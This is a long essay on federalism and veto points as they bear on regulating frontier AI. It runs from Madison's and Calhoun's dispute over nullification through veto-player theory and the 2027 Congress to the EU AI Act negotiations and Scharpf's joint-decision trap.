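Madison's best-known objection was that seven states could "give the law and even the Constn. to 17". Overruling a nullification would take 18 of the Union's 24 states, so seven states that supported the nullification could block the other 17. Madison accepted that the seven might sometimes be right, but he thought a permanent rule giving so few states this power would destroy free government.

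In *Notes on Nullification*, Madison added that a state with six allies could strike out one part of the Constitution after another. The Constitution was a package of concessions in which states accepted parts they disliked to get others, and a majority might well have rejected every part if people had voted on each separately. Ordinary laws contain such bargains too. If Congress preempted state AI rules in exchange for federal audits, a state that could void the audits within its borders would undo half the deal.

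Madison also pointed out that some laws work only if they apply in every state. If one port refuses to collect an import duty, goods will enter there and the duty will fail everywhere. In the *Notes* he imagined some states at war with a foreign country while others traded with it. A safety rule for frontier models is similar. If one state nullified the rule, a company could train a dangerous model there, and people in the other states would still be at risk.

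Madison thought Calhoun's claim that a veto forces compromise was true of the branches of a single government, but not of a state and the federal government. The House and Senate must agree on a bill because neither can pass it alone. A state and the federal government each have their own legislature, executive, courts and armed force, so each can go ahead without the other. Madison predicted that their officers would meet while enforcing contradictory orders, and that the outcome would depend on which side had more men nearby.

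He said a mistreated minority could rely first on the checks within the government, then on elections, then on a constitutional amendment. If all of these failed and the oppression was intolerable, people kept a natural right to resist, but this was a right of revolution and no constitution could contain it. He added that a minority inside Virginia had the same remedies against Virginia's majority. Calhoun fairly replied that elections only change who oppresses whom. A group that is always outnumbered will never hold power. But Calhoun never explained why minorities within a state should have to rely on remedies he thought useless for the state itself. Ross Lence, the editor of *Union and Liberty*, includes this among the questions the theory leaves open, along with who decides which groups are important enough to have a veto.

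### The interest behind the veto

South Carolina's leaders were worried about federal power over slavery as well as the price of cotton, according to the introduction to *South Carolina's Exposition and Protest Against the Tariff of 1828*. Calhoun told a friend, Virgil Maxcy, much the same thing in September 1830, describing the tariff as the occasion of the conflict rather than its real cause. The *Exposition* warns that those attacking southern profits might attack southern labor next. Many Northerners saw the connection between the tariff and slavery at the time, according to the introduction to Madison's *On the Nullifying Doctrine*.

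Calhoun considered slavery consistent with his principles. In 1837 he told the Senate it was "a positive good". In the *Disquisition* he rejects the idea that all men are born free and equal, and calls liberty a reward that only the intelligent and virtuous have earned.

Calhoun's theory assumes that individuals can safely trust their own section to speak for them because everyone in it wants the same things from the government. This was obviously false in his own state, South Carolina, where enslaved people were about 54% of the population in the 1830 census and could not vote. A veto for the state would have let slaveholders speak for the people they enslaved and block the only government that might have freed them.

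Opponents of slavery defied federal law too. In the 1850s Wisconsin's supreme court freed Sherman Booth, an editor who had helped a man escape from slave catchers, and held the federal Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859). South Carolina's leaders had never wanted states to have a general right to refuse federal laws, and when the state seceded in 1860, one of its official complaints was that northern states had been nullifying them.

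Southern politicians revived nullification after the Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that states could not segregate public schools by race. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, and President Dwight Eisenhower sent in the army to protect them. The school board then asked to delay desegregation for two and a half years because of the unrest, which state officials had done a lot to cause. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) the Court refused, in an opinion that all nine justices signed individually. It held that states could not nullify the constitutional right "openly and directly" or through "evasive schemes".

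*Cooper* concerned the Constitution rather than an ordinary statute, and scholars still debate its claim that the Court's own interpretations are the supreme law of the land. But *Ableman* had already rejected a state's attempt to void an act of Congress, and federal courts have kept to that position. A state that considers a federal AI law unconstitutional can sue, but it can't suspend the law while it seeks the support of twelve other states.

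### Can the argument be separated from slavery?

Calhoun's bad reasons for wanting a veto don't prove that vetoes are a mistake. Two later bodies of work contain similar ideas without his politics.

In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), the political scientist Arend Lijphart argued that countries deeply divided by religion or language can remain democratic if their main groups govern together. One of the four features he recommended was a mutual veto, which he recognized as Calhoun's concurrent majority. He worried that the veto could lead to the tyranny of a minority, but gave three reasons to think this unlikely. A group that uses its veto too often can expect others to use theirs against it. Having a veto makes a group feel secure, so it rarely needs to use it. All the groups can also see the danger of deadlock.

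The evidence on concurrent majorities is mixed. Belgium requires majorities of both the Dutch-speaking and the French-speaking members of parliament for certain laws about language and the structure of the state, and it has remained one country. Cyprus's 1960 constitution required separate majorities of Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members for tax laws. In 1961, Turkish Cypriot members held up taxes to press the government to carry out other parts of the constitutional settlement, and by the end of 1963 the arrangement had collapsed in violence. Cyprus had other serious problems, but its leaders did not avoid deadlock even though they could see the danger.

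Lijphart's case for the veto depends on having a few groups with stable memberships and leaders who can speak for them. American states do not meet these conditions on frontier AI. Californians include the staff of AI companies, people who fear those companies and many who have never thought about the question. The veto would go to whoever controlled the state government.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which decisions will come up. The choice depends on two kinds of cost. External costs are what other people's decisions impose on you. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, including buying off people who hold out for a better deal. Let N be the number of people who must agree. External costs, C(N), fall as N rises and reach zero when everyone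 must agree, because you can then refuse anything that harms you. Decision costs, D(N), rise with N, steeply near unanimity, when each person knows that the others can't do without them. The best rule minimizes C(N) + D(N).

Nothing in this calculation favors a bare majority. Buchanan and Tullock thought people would want broader agreement for decisions that could seriously harm them, such as by threatening their property, and would accept quicker rules for less important ones. This is a much better argument for supermajorities than Calhoun's, because it takes into account how hard consent is to get and allows the required level of agreement to vary by subject.

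A veto, or any increase in N, protects you from harmful laws but not from harm done by your neighbors. Buchanan and Tullock recognized that private action also imposes external costs, and they compared these with the costs of collective decisions. Someone who fears an unsafe AI model more than a clumsy safety rule would therefore choose a lower N, and a developer who fears the clumsy rule more would choose a higher one.

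In a 1969 article, the American political scientist Douglas Rae weighed the fear of getting an unwanted law against the fear of losing a wanted one. He supposed that people dislike both outcomes equally and don't know which future proposals they will support. Under those conditions, he argued, simple majority rule gives them the best chance of being on the winning side. A veto is attractive only to someone who thinks unwanted action is usually worse than unwanted inaction. Calhoun always assumed this. In the *Disquisition*, oppression comes from rulers or from a majority that controls the government, never from private people whom the government leaves alone. That omission suited slaveholders, because their power over other people was private and a more active federal government was the main threat to it. Anyone who applies the theory to dangerous technology has to account for the harm that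 private people can do when the government leaves them alone.

### Either government or both

Congress and the states currently have concurrent power over AI safety, so either can act without the other. Despite the similar name, a concurrent majority would require both to agree.

Suppose Congress has a 40% chance of adopting a particular safety rule over some period, a large state has a 50% chance, and the two decisions are independent. If either may act, the chance that neither adopts the rule is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The chance of some rule is therefore 70%, though a state's rule directly binds only those who do business there. If both must agree, the chance of a rule is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If a moratorium stops the state and does not change Congress's behavior, the chance is 40%.

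The same scandal or lobbying campaign can influence both governments, so their real decisions are not independent. The table compares independent decisions with the opposite extreme, in which the state acts whenever Congress would.

| Arrangement | Chance of a rule if decisions are independent | Chance of a rule if decisions move together |
|---|---|---|
| Either may act | 70% | 50% |
| Only Congress may act | 40% | 40% |
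| Both must agree | 20% | 40% |

The more alike the two governments are, the less the choice of arrangement matters. A higher chance of getting a rule is good only if the rule is good. The same figures apply to a badly designed rule that would delay useful models without making anyone safer, and Calhoun would have seen the 20% as support for his position.

The difference grows quickly with the number of vetoes. If each of the fifty states had a 95% chance of consenting to a federal rule, and they decided independently, all fifty would consent only about 7.7% of the time (0.95^50), so the rule would usually fail even if nearly everyone in nearly every state supported it.

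Requiring the consent of three-fourths of the states, or 38, is far less severe. If each state had a 95% chance of consenting, the rule would almost always pass. But the chance of passage falls quickly as support drops, to about 81% if each state has an 80% chance of consenting and only about 22% if each has a 70% chance. New safety rules for a powerful industry are unlikely to start with much more support than that.

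### A state veto over a federal AI rule

With fifty states, Madison's seven states would become thirteen, because the remaining 37 are one short of three-fourths. The Census Bureau estimates that in July 2024 the thirteen smallest states, from Wyoming (about 588,000 people) to Idaho (about 2 million), had 15.0 million residents in total, or 4.4% of a national population of 340 million. If a bare majority in each of these states opposed a federal frontier AI rule, little more than 2% of the country's population could block it.

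The thirteen largest states have about 62% of the population, so a blocking group could also represent most Americans. The rule treats such a group the same as one that represents a minority. The European Union reduces this problem by also counting how many people the blocking governments represent.

To stop a federal rule, an AI company would only need to persuade thirteen state legislatures, and lobbying is cheaper in small states. The legislatures would not need to share a philosophy. Vermont and Wyoming, for example, are both among the thirteen smallest states but agree on very little. Under Calhoun's full doctrine, the company could start with one state, which could suspend the rule within its borders while the others argued about it.

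If the veto went to interests rather than states, as the *Disquisition* proposes, the companies might not need to lobby. A frontier AI law looks general but places its heavier duties on a few large developers, much as the tariff looked general but fell mainly on planters. By Calhoun's test, the law would affect these developers "unequally and injuriously", so they would have a strong claim to a veto over their own regulation. People whom an AI accident might kill would have a much weaker claim, because the harm would come from a company rather than a law.

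Calhoun might have made an exception for a catastrophe. He held that liberty must yield to protection when the two conflict, because "the existence of the race is of greater moment than its improvement". In the *Exposition* he also accepted that some powers affect the whole country and that no state can exercise them alone without harming others. Both remarks support federal authority over risks that cross state lines. But he would still have required the major interests to consent before the government used that authority, and he relied on a shared sense of emergency to make them agree. Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and may still disagree when it is too late to act.

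A veto can protect a state from a rule but not from a danger created elsewhere. If Idaho blocked a federal safety rule, it would spare its companies some paperwork, but its residents would be no safer from a model trained in Texas. South Carolina, by contrast, could have escaped the tariff by refusing to collect it.

A narrower consent requirement would avoid some of these problems. Congress could set a federal floor by ordinary majority and make any federal ceiling apply only in states that accept it. A state that refused the ceiling would keep its own stricter law as well as the federal minimum, so its refusal would not leave anyone with less protection. However, this arrangement would not help people in other states who object to California's rules.

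## Veto points: how decision rules protect the existing rule

A federal AI law needs no state's consent, but it can still fail at many stages in Washington. A committee can ignore the bill, 41 senators can refuse to end debate on it, and the president can veto it. Political scientists call these stages veto points. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the existing rule can change. The existing rule, or status quo, is whatever stays in force if nobody adopts anything new.

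### Why Swedish doctors lost and Swiss doctors won

The idea of veto points comes from a study of health insurance. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Immergut (1990) asked why doctors had defeated government plans in some countries but not others. In 1929, Sweden, France and Switzerland all merely subsidized voluntary insurance. By 1970, Sweden had national insurance and salaried hospital doctors, France had national insurance and controls on doctors' fees, and Swiss politicians had repeatedly failed to pass national insurance.

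Elite private doctors in all three countries opposed these reforms. Swedish doctors lost the most even though their profession was the strongest, so professional strength did not decide the outcome. Sweden had only 89 doctors per 100,000 people in 1958, against 141 in Switzerland, so its doctors were harder to replace. About 92% of them belonged to the medical association in 1970, compared with 60–65% in France.

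Immergut argues that a law has to get through a chain of decisions, and that the chain was different in each country. The Swedish cabinet had reliable majorities in both houses of parliament, so nobody could stop a plan once the cabinet had agreed on it. French governments before 1958 had no stable majority, and doctors could appeal to members of parliament. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already passed.

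Three countries are a small sample, and the unusual strength of Sweden's governing party might explain part of the result. France is better evidence because its rules changed. A new constitution in 1958 let the government bypass parliament more easily, and in 1960 the government imposed fee controls by decree on largely the same doctors who had blocked such controls before.

The power of AI companies should also depend on whether they want to block a federal law or pass one. To stop a federal safety rule, a frontier developer needs either 41 senators or the president. Calhoun would have given each major interest a formal veto, and a company with good access to the right senators may have nearly that much power in practice. But a company that wants Congress to preempt state laws has to win at every stage, because its opponents can block the bill at any of them.

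### What can beat the existing rule

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. Tsebelis argued that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, meaning those who must agree to a change, when they disagree more with one another, and when each is more united internally. The United States has three veto players for ordinary laws: the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that can beat the existing rule its winset. It contains only proposals that every veto player prefers to the existing rule. An empty winset means nothing can pass, and a small one rules out large changes.

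Calhoun argued about who should hold a veto, whereas Tsebelis describes what happens once somebody has one and takes no side on whether change should be easy. People will want many veto players if they like the existing rule and few if they dislike it, which Tsebelis calls a tautology that is surprisingly easy to forget.

Some evidence supports the theory. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) reports that European governments with more veto players passed fewer significant labor laws. The relationship was strongest for coalitions with no more parties than they needed for a majority, which makes sense because each party could bring the government down.

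### A scale from no rules to strict licensing

Suppose every possible rule for frontier AI fits on a scale from 0, meaning no rules, to 100, meaning that developers need a license under strict conditions. In this invented example, the House wants a rule at 60. The pivotal senator, whose vote is the 60th needed to end debate, wants 45, and the president wants 20. Each prefers whichever option is closer to their own position and accepts a proposal if it and the existing rule are equally close.

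The president wants 20, so if the existing rule is 10, he will accept anything up to 30, which is equally far from 20. The pivotal senator will accept anything up to 80, and the House will accept anything stricter than the existing rule, so nothing above the president's limit of 30 can pass.

| Veto player | Preferred rule | Accepts if the existing rule is 10 | Accepts if the existing rule is 30 |
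|---|---|---|---|
| House | 60 | 10 to 100 | 30 to 90 |
| Pivotal senator | 45 | 10 to 80 | 30 to 60 |
| President | 20 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 |
| All three | | 10 to 30 | only 30 |

Congress writes the bill, and the president can only sign or veto it. The House would therefore propose 30, the strictest rule he will accept. If the roles were reversed, the president would propose 20 and the House would accept it. Tsebelis calls this advantage agenda control, and he thinks it makes Congress stronger in lawmaking than the president, despite the attention presidents get.

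Now suppose that states have passed their own laws and developers follow them nationwide, so the effective rule is already 30. The House and the pivotal senator want a stricter rule, and the president wants a weaker one. No change pleases all three, so nothing passes. The same is true wherever the existing rule lies between 20 and 60, a range called the gridlock interval, because any change would move the rule further from what either the president or the House wants.

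Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, so the president's preference isn't always the limit. In *Pivotal Politics*, the political scientist Krehbiel argues that the decisive legislator is the one whose vote ends a filibuster or completes an override, rather than the one who provides a simple majority. Nyhan (2010) calls these legislators the filibuster pivot and the veto pivot. If the veto pivot were at 25, Congress could move a rule of 10 as far as 40 over the president's objection. But it could not move a rule of 30, because the veto pivot, like the president, would want it weakened.

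Statistical tests of this kind of model have given mixed results. The filibuster, for example, explains little about lawmaking before the 1970s, when senators rarely used it. The model is still useful for seeing who benefits from a deadlock.

### Who benefits when Congress does nothing

Before any state had a frontier AI law, a company that wanted no rules could wait, because a deadlocked Congress would not pass any. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and it stays in force if Congress deadlocks. A company that dislikes it now needs the House, the Senate and the president to agree on a federal law that overrides it. This helps to explain why an industry that usually has little to fear from a slow Congress has been asking it to act quickly.

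Federal veto points therefore favor existing rules, whether those rules promote safety or innovation. They make it difficult to pass a federal safety rule and equally difficult to preempt a state one. The gridlock that hinders federal AI safety legislation also protects SB 53 from preemption.

In the example, states could raise the effective rule from 30 to 60 without any response from Congress. If they went to 80, the House would consider that too strict and propose 60, and the pivotal senator and the president would agree. State legislators who want to keep their laws therefore have a reason not to make them much stricter than the friendlier chamber of Congress wants.

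Doing nothing can leave things worse than they were, however, which is why Tsebelis notes that "default solution" is a more accurate term than "status quo." A law written for the AI models of 2025 may give much less protection against the models of 2028, even if its text stays the same. Suppose new capabilities reduce the effective rule from 30 to 15. The president will now accept some tightening, but only up to 25, so Congress can't restore the rule to 30. States may be able to update their own laws sooner, as long as Congress hasn't stopped them.

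A disaster could break the deadlock by changing what politicians want, but the new rule would come too late to prevent that disaster. If an AI attack moved the president from 20 to 50, the rule could move from 30 to 60. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Krehbiel's model, policy often swings dramatically when it does move.

Deadlock also encourages people outside the legislature to make policy. Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to have more freedom when legislators are too divided to overrule them. A president who can't get preemption through Congress has a similar reason to try an executive order.

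### Trading safety duties for preemption

The scale treats the House as one person, ignores committees and party leaders who can keep a bill from reaching a vote, and assumes that politicians know what each rule would do. Its biggest omission is that legislators can trade. They disagree about how strict the duties on developers should be and how much state law Congress should displace, and some care far more about one issue than the other.

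Another scale measures preemption, from 0 for leaving all state AI laws alone to 100 for displacing all of them. The existing situation is 30 on strictness, because of state laws, and 0 on preemption. A proposed package sets both at 50. If a point on one scale matters as much as a point on the other, the distance between two positions is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, as on a map.

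| Veto player | Preferred strictness | Preferred preemption | Distance from existing situation | Distance from package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 60 | 20 | 36.1 | 31.6 |
| Pivotal senator | 45 | 50 | 52.2 | 5.0 |
| President | 20 | 100 | 100.5 | 58.3 |

All three are closer to the package than to the existing rule, so it passes. The president would have vetoed a strictness of 50 on its own, and the House would have rejected that much preemption on its own. Tsebelis thought a real legislature was unlikely ever to decide along a single dimension, and AI preemption is a good example because the package depends on both strictness and preemption.

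The FRONTIER Act began as roughly this trade. Trahan's redraft would let stricter state laws stand, and Lau and colleagues report that it would also add duties on AI systems that help build their successors. In the example, this is like keeping the strictness and dropping most of the preemption. More Democrats may like the bill, but the president would lose his reason to sign it.

Legislators can also make a deal harder to refuse by attaching it to a bill that has to pass. In November 2026, members of both parties were trying to put export controls on AI chips into the annual defense bill. Vetoing that bill to keep the export rules unchanged would delay the whole defense program, which vetoing a separate chip bill would not do. Supporters of preemption could use the same tactic, so a state law that looks safe when Congress debates AI on its own may be much less safe when preemption is part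 of a budget negotiation.

### Do federal procedures protect the states?

Some legal scholars think the way Washington makes law already gives the states enough protection. The best-known version of this argument is a 1954 article by Herbert Wechsler, a law professor at Columbia. According to *Flashback Friday*, a series that revisits older articles on federalism, Wechsler emphasized the states' role in composing the national government, particularly their representation in Congress. Every state has two senators regardless of population, and presidential candidates have to win states rather than a national vote. Wechsler expected these arrangements to make Congress reluctant to intrude on the states, so he saw less need for judges to stop it.

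The Supreme Court largely accepted this argument in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985). It let Congress apply federal wage rules to a city's transit workers and held that states should look mainly to the political process for protection. The anti-commandeering rule, which came later, does not stop Congress from preempting state law, so politics remains the states' main defense against preemption.

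Larry Kramer, another law professor, agreed in a 2000 article that politics protects the states, but he thought Wechsler had the wrong explanation. Senators represent the people of a state, which is different from protecting the powers of its government. State legislatures chose senators until 1913, when voters began electing them directly. A senator from Ohio can win votes with a popular federal law that leaves the Ohio legislature with less power. So California's two senators may want to protect the state's AI law, but the other 98 have no particular reason to.

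Kramer thought that political parties protected the states more than veto points did. State and national politicians in the same party share donors, volunteers and voters, and many members of Congress started in state politics, so they have reasons to listen to each other. His account suggests that the new Congress will treat state AI laws more gently than the old one did. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships as well as both chambers, and a Democratic speaker will not want a fight with the governor of California. But this protection depends on who wins elections, so a Republican state whose AI law Democrats in Congress dislike should expect much less of it.

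States can also gain influence by running federal programs. *States in the Separation of Powers* (Young, 2025) contrasts Edward Corwin's 1950 view that such cooperation was concentrating power in Washington with Heather Gerken's 2010 argument that it gives states "the power of the servant", since the federal government depends on them. There is no large federal AI safety program for states to run, so they can't yet bargain this way.

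Bradford Clark, a law professor at George Washington University, makes an argument about procedure instead. Clark (2008), in *The Procedural Safeguards of Federalism*, builds on his earlier work on the Supremacy Clause. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The Supremacy Clause makes only three kinds of federal law supreme over state law: the Constitution, statutes and treaties.
2. The Constitution sets a demanding procedure for adopting each of them.
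3. The Senate, where every state has an equal vote, takes part in all of these procedures.
4. If nobody has completed one of the procedures, state law continues to apply.

On this view, the Constitution protects state law partly by making federal statutes hard to pass. In *The Perils of Theory*, a response to Clark's earlier article, Strauss calls Clark's account of the clause's politics cogent and connects it to the bargain between large and small states at the founding. Small states feared domination by the large ones, and an equal vote in the Senate was one of their conditions for agreeing. That vote still gives them a lot of power. The 21 smallest states have only about 11% of the country's population, but their 42 senators are enough to sustain a filibuster. These states would rarely vote together, though, because they include both very liberal and very conservative ones.

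The same procedures make federal laws hard to repeal, which weakens Clark's argument. They protect whatever rule is in force, as Clark accepts. They help the states today because no federal statute preempts their frontier AI laws. If Congress passed a federal ceiling next year, the procedures would protect the ceiling instead. States that later wanted to respond to a more dangerous model would have to get a repeal through the House, the Senate and the president, while AI companies would need to block it at only one of those points. Congress banned state air fare rules in 1978, and the ban is still in force. The difficulty of repeal is a strong reason to give any preemption clause an expiry date, after which the states would regain their power if Congress were deadlocked.

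### The Congress of January 2027

Democrats now have 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026). Their total rose from 259 on December 3, when a recount in Minnesota confirmed another gain. Two Louisiana seats will go to runoffs on December 12 (*Democrats Still Aren't Done Winning the Midterm Elections*, The New Republic, 2026), so the final Democratic total will be between 260 and 262. Democrats will also have 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

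These majorities are large, but too small for Democrats to make law alone. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats support the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

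Winning both Louisiana seats would reduce the 30 to 28. Trump said after the election that he had "total veto power, so they have to come to us", according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has conceded that Trump won't sign everything Democrats pass, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026).

Republicans who want to preempt state AI laws have an even harder task. They would need 16 Democratic senators to end debate and between 43 and 45 Democratic votes in the House. They would also have to persuade Democratic leaders to schedule the vote, or bypass them. If the parties simply oppose each other, Congress will therefore most likely pass no statute of either kind, and the state laws will remain in force.

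AI doesn't divide the parties neatly, though. A Republican-controlled Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and one of its three leaders is a Texas Republican. A modest safety bill might win four Republican senators, but eleven would be much harder to find for a bill that Trump has vetoed.

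Divided government may also matter less than it appears. David Mayhew found in 1991 that Congress had passed about as many important laws under divided government as when one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency. Tsebelis attributes this to the filibuster, which forces even a party that holds all three to find votes in the other party. Republicans had all three in 2025 and 2026, but with 53 senators they still needed seven Democrats to pass an ordinary preemption bill.

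The main exception is for budget bills, which can pass the Senate with 51 votes. Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that strict rules limit these bills to matters such as spending and taxes. They are therefore a poor way to require safety tests or audits. A simple majority could have passed the moratorium because it was part of a budget bill.

A majority can also weaken or abolish the filibuster by voting to set a new precedent. Democrats would need 51 votes, because the Republican vice president would break a tie against them. They could lose five of their senators and still succeed. Schumer has not said whether he would try. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged him for the leadership and lost on December 1, wanted to end the filibuster. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene 2026) reports that the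 party is divided.

Abolishing the filibuster might achieve very little for AI safety rules before the next presidential term. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) makes this point about the Democrats' plans in general, since Trump could still veto their bills until 2029. The same is true on the invented scale. The pivotal senator at 45 lies between the president at 20 and the House at 60, so the senator accepts anything those two both accept, and removing the senator's veto changes nothing.

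Abolishing the filibuster would matter under a different president. Suppose a president who wanted a rule of 70 took office in 2029, when the effective rule was 40. The House and the president would both accept 60, but the pivotal senator would accept nothing above 50. Without the filibuster, Congress could pass the rule of 60. If the other party won, Congress could just as easily pass a federal ceiling with 51 senators and no votes from the minority. Democrats who want to abolish the filibuster to pass a federal safety law therefore have to weigh that law against the risk of losing the state laws that the filibuster now helps protect.

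## The European Union: member governments with blocking votes

In the European Union, national governments vote on nearly every law, whereas American states have no vote on federal AI laws. In 2024, the EU's national governments adopted the AI Act, which includes safety rules for the most capable models. The EU is a union of 27 sovereign countries rather than a federal state. Its members have agreed by treaty to make some laws together, and they can leave, as Britain did in 2020. Even so, the AI Act shows what can happen to frontier AI rules when member governments can block them.

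The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The same text must then pass both the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where a minister from each country votes for its government. Negotiators usually settle the text in closed meetings called trilogues before the final votes.

### How many governments it takes

The Council adopts about 80% of EU laws by qualified majority, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. A law proposed by the Commission needs the votes of at least 55% of the governments, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

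Thirteen governments can block a law regardless of their countries' populations, because the other 14 are too few to pass it. A smaller group can block it if it includes at least four governments and represents more than 35% of the EU's population.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counted about 449 million people in the EU at the start of 2024. Germany (83 million), France (68 million) and Italy (59 million) together had about 47% of them. The table shows what these three could do with and without allies.

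| Governments voting no or abstaining | Share of EU population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 47% | The law passes, because only three governments oppose it |
| France, Germany, Italy, Malta | 47% | The law fails |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 32% | The law passes, because the four represent too few people |

If only the three large countries objected, the other 24 would represent about 53% of the population, well short of the required 65%. The law would still pass, because the population requirement doesn't apply when fewer than four governments oppose a law. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), two researchers at the European Parliament, explain that this rule makes it harder for large states to block proposals together. But the fourth country can be as small as Malta, which has little more than half a million people.

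The thirteen smallest members can also block a law together, though they have only about 10% of the EU's population. Thirteen is nearly half of the EU's 27 members, which is still a larger share than Calhoun's rule would require in the United States, where thirteen states are about a quarter of the total.

### France, Germany and Italy against binding duties

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with stricter duties for riskier uses such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT came out the following year, legislators also had to decide what to do about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build many products. The Parliament and the Spanish government, which was chairing the Council, wanted stricter rules for "high-impact" models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), developers would have had to test whether people could get past such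 a model's safeguards before they released it, and to accept outside audits afterwards.

France, Germany and Italy objected under pressure from the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, according to Verfassungsblog. Euractiv (2023) reported that the whole Act was at risk by November 10, 2023. Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), arguing that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself" and that the EU should not impose untested rules on foundation models.

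They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, limits and safety test results. A European body could check the cards, but nobody would face sanctions at first. The EU could introduce sanctions later if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the problem, but only after a study of what had gone wrong. The three governments also opposed a separate, stricter tier for some foundation models.

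Their argument for regulating applications is reasonable for a hiring tool, because a regulator can inspect the employers who use it. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon will not report it to a regulator. It therefore makes sense to require the developer to test for the danger before release.

The Parliament wanted the duties in the Act itself. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, had said on November 15 that he did not want to leave them to later measures, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that the joint paper was "a declaration of war".

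### What the three governments obtained

On December 8, after a session of more than 36 hours, the negotiators agreed on two tiers of rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this second tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's frontier law.

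| | What the three governments proposed | What the AI Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | A model card | Documentation for all models, plus risk duties for the most capable |
| Stricter tier | None | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Fines | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Codes | The main instrument | A voluntary way for developers to show that they comply |

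France, Germany and Italy lost on the main question, because the Act has binding duties, a stricter tier and fines. It does have some features that resemble what they wanted, such as a code of practice that developers can follow and a delay that kept the Commission from fining them until August 2026, a year after the duties began. But other governments and the Parliament also had reasons to give companies time and flexibility, so these features don't prove that the joint paper influenced the Act.

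After the deal, France tried to gather enough governments to win further concessions or reject the text. Austria also had doubts, which gave France a plausible group of four countries. PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* describes the four as able to derail the law. But Austria was worried about data protection, while France and Germany wanted lighter rules for AI developers.

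The attempt failed when Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced on January 30, 2024, that Germany would support the deal. France and Italy together have only 28% of the EU's population. To block the Act without Germany, they would have needed at least two more governments representing about 30 million more people. That would have required winning over Poland, several medium-sized countries, or Spain, which had negotiated the deal.

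Bertuzzi (2024), a journalist who followed the negotiations, also found divisions within governments. Wissing was isolated from his coalition partners. France's economy ministry disliked the deal, but its culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders and its interior ministry was happy with the exceptions for police. Calhoun assumed that a section of the country would hold a single position, but here even individual governments were divided. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and was chairing the G7, where AI was a major topic, so it decided to avoid a fight.

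The ambassadors of all 27 countries approved the text on February 2. France had obtained a regular update of the threshold for systemic risk and a reference to trade secrets in the Act's preamble, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The French economy ministry said "we have been heard", but it had good reason to claim this after giving up its opposition, and a source told Agence Europe that there had been few last-minute changes. France blocked nothing and made small changes to the text, though it kept some chance to influence how the Commission would apply it. The Parliament approved the Act in March, and the ministers formally adopted it on May 21.

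### The joint-decision trap

The outcome is surprising if one expects governments with blocking votes to agree only on weak rules. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave the best-known reasons for expecting this. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, compared West German federalism with the European Community, the EU's predecessor, and argued that both tended to produce poor policies and then keep them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

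1. Central decisions depend directly on the consent of member governments, which protect their own powers and budgets as well as their voters' interests.
2. Their consent has to be unanimous, or nearly so.
3. If they can't agree to change a common policy, the old policy continues, even when circumstances have made it a bad one.
4. The common policy may also stop each government from dealing with the problem on its own.

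The third step is the main difference from a one-off contract. If people can't agree on a new contract, each goes on as before. Once governments have a common policy, it binds all of them until they agree to change it, and any government that benefits from it can block a change.

Farm policy was Scharpf's main European example. The Community guaranteed farmers prices far above the world market, so they produced surpluses that the Community had to buy. The policy cost more than 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) in 1976 and 16.5 billion in 1984. West Germany was one of the largest contributors to the budget, but it had insisted on the high prices to protect its farmers. By the time governments understood what the policy would cost, they needed unanimity to change it.

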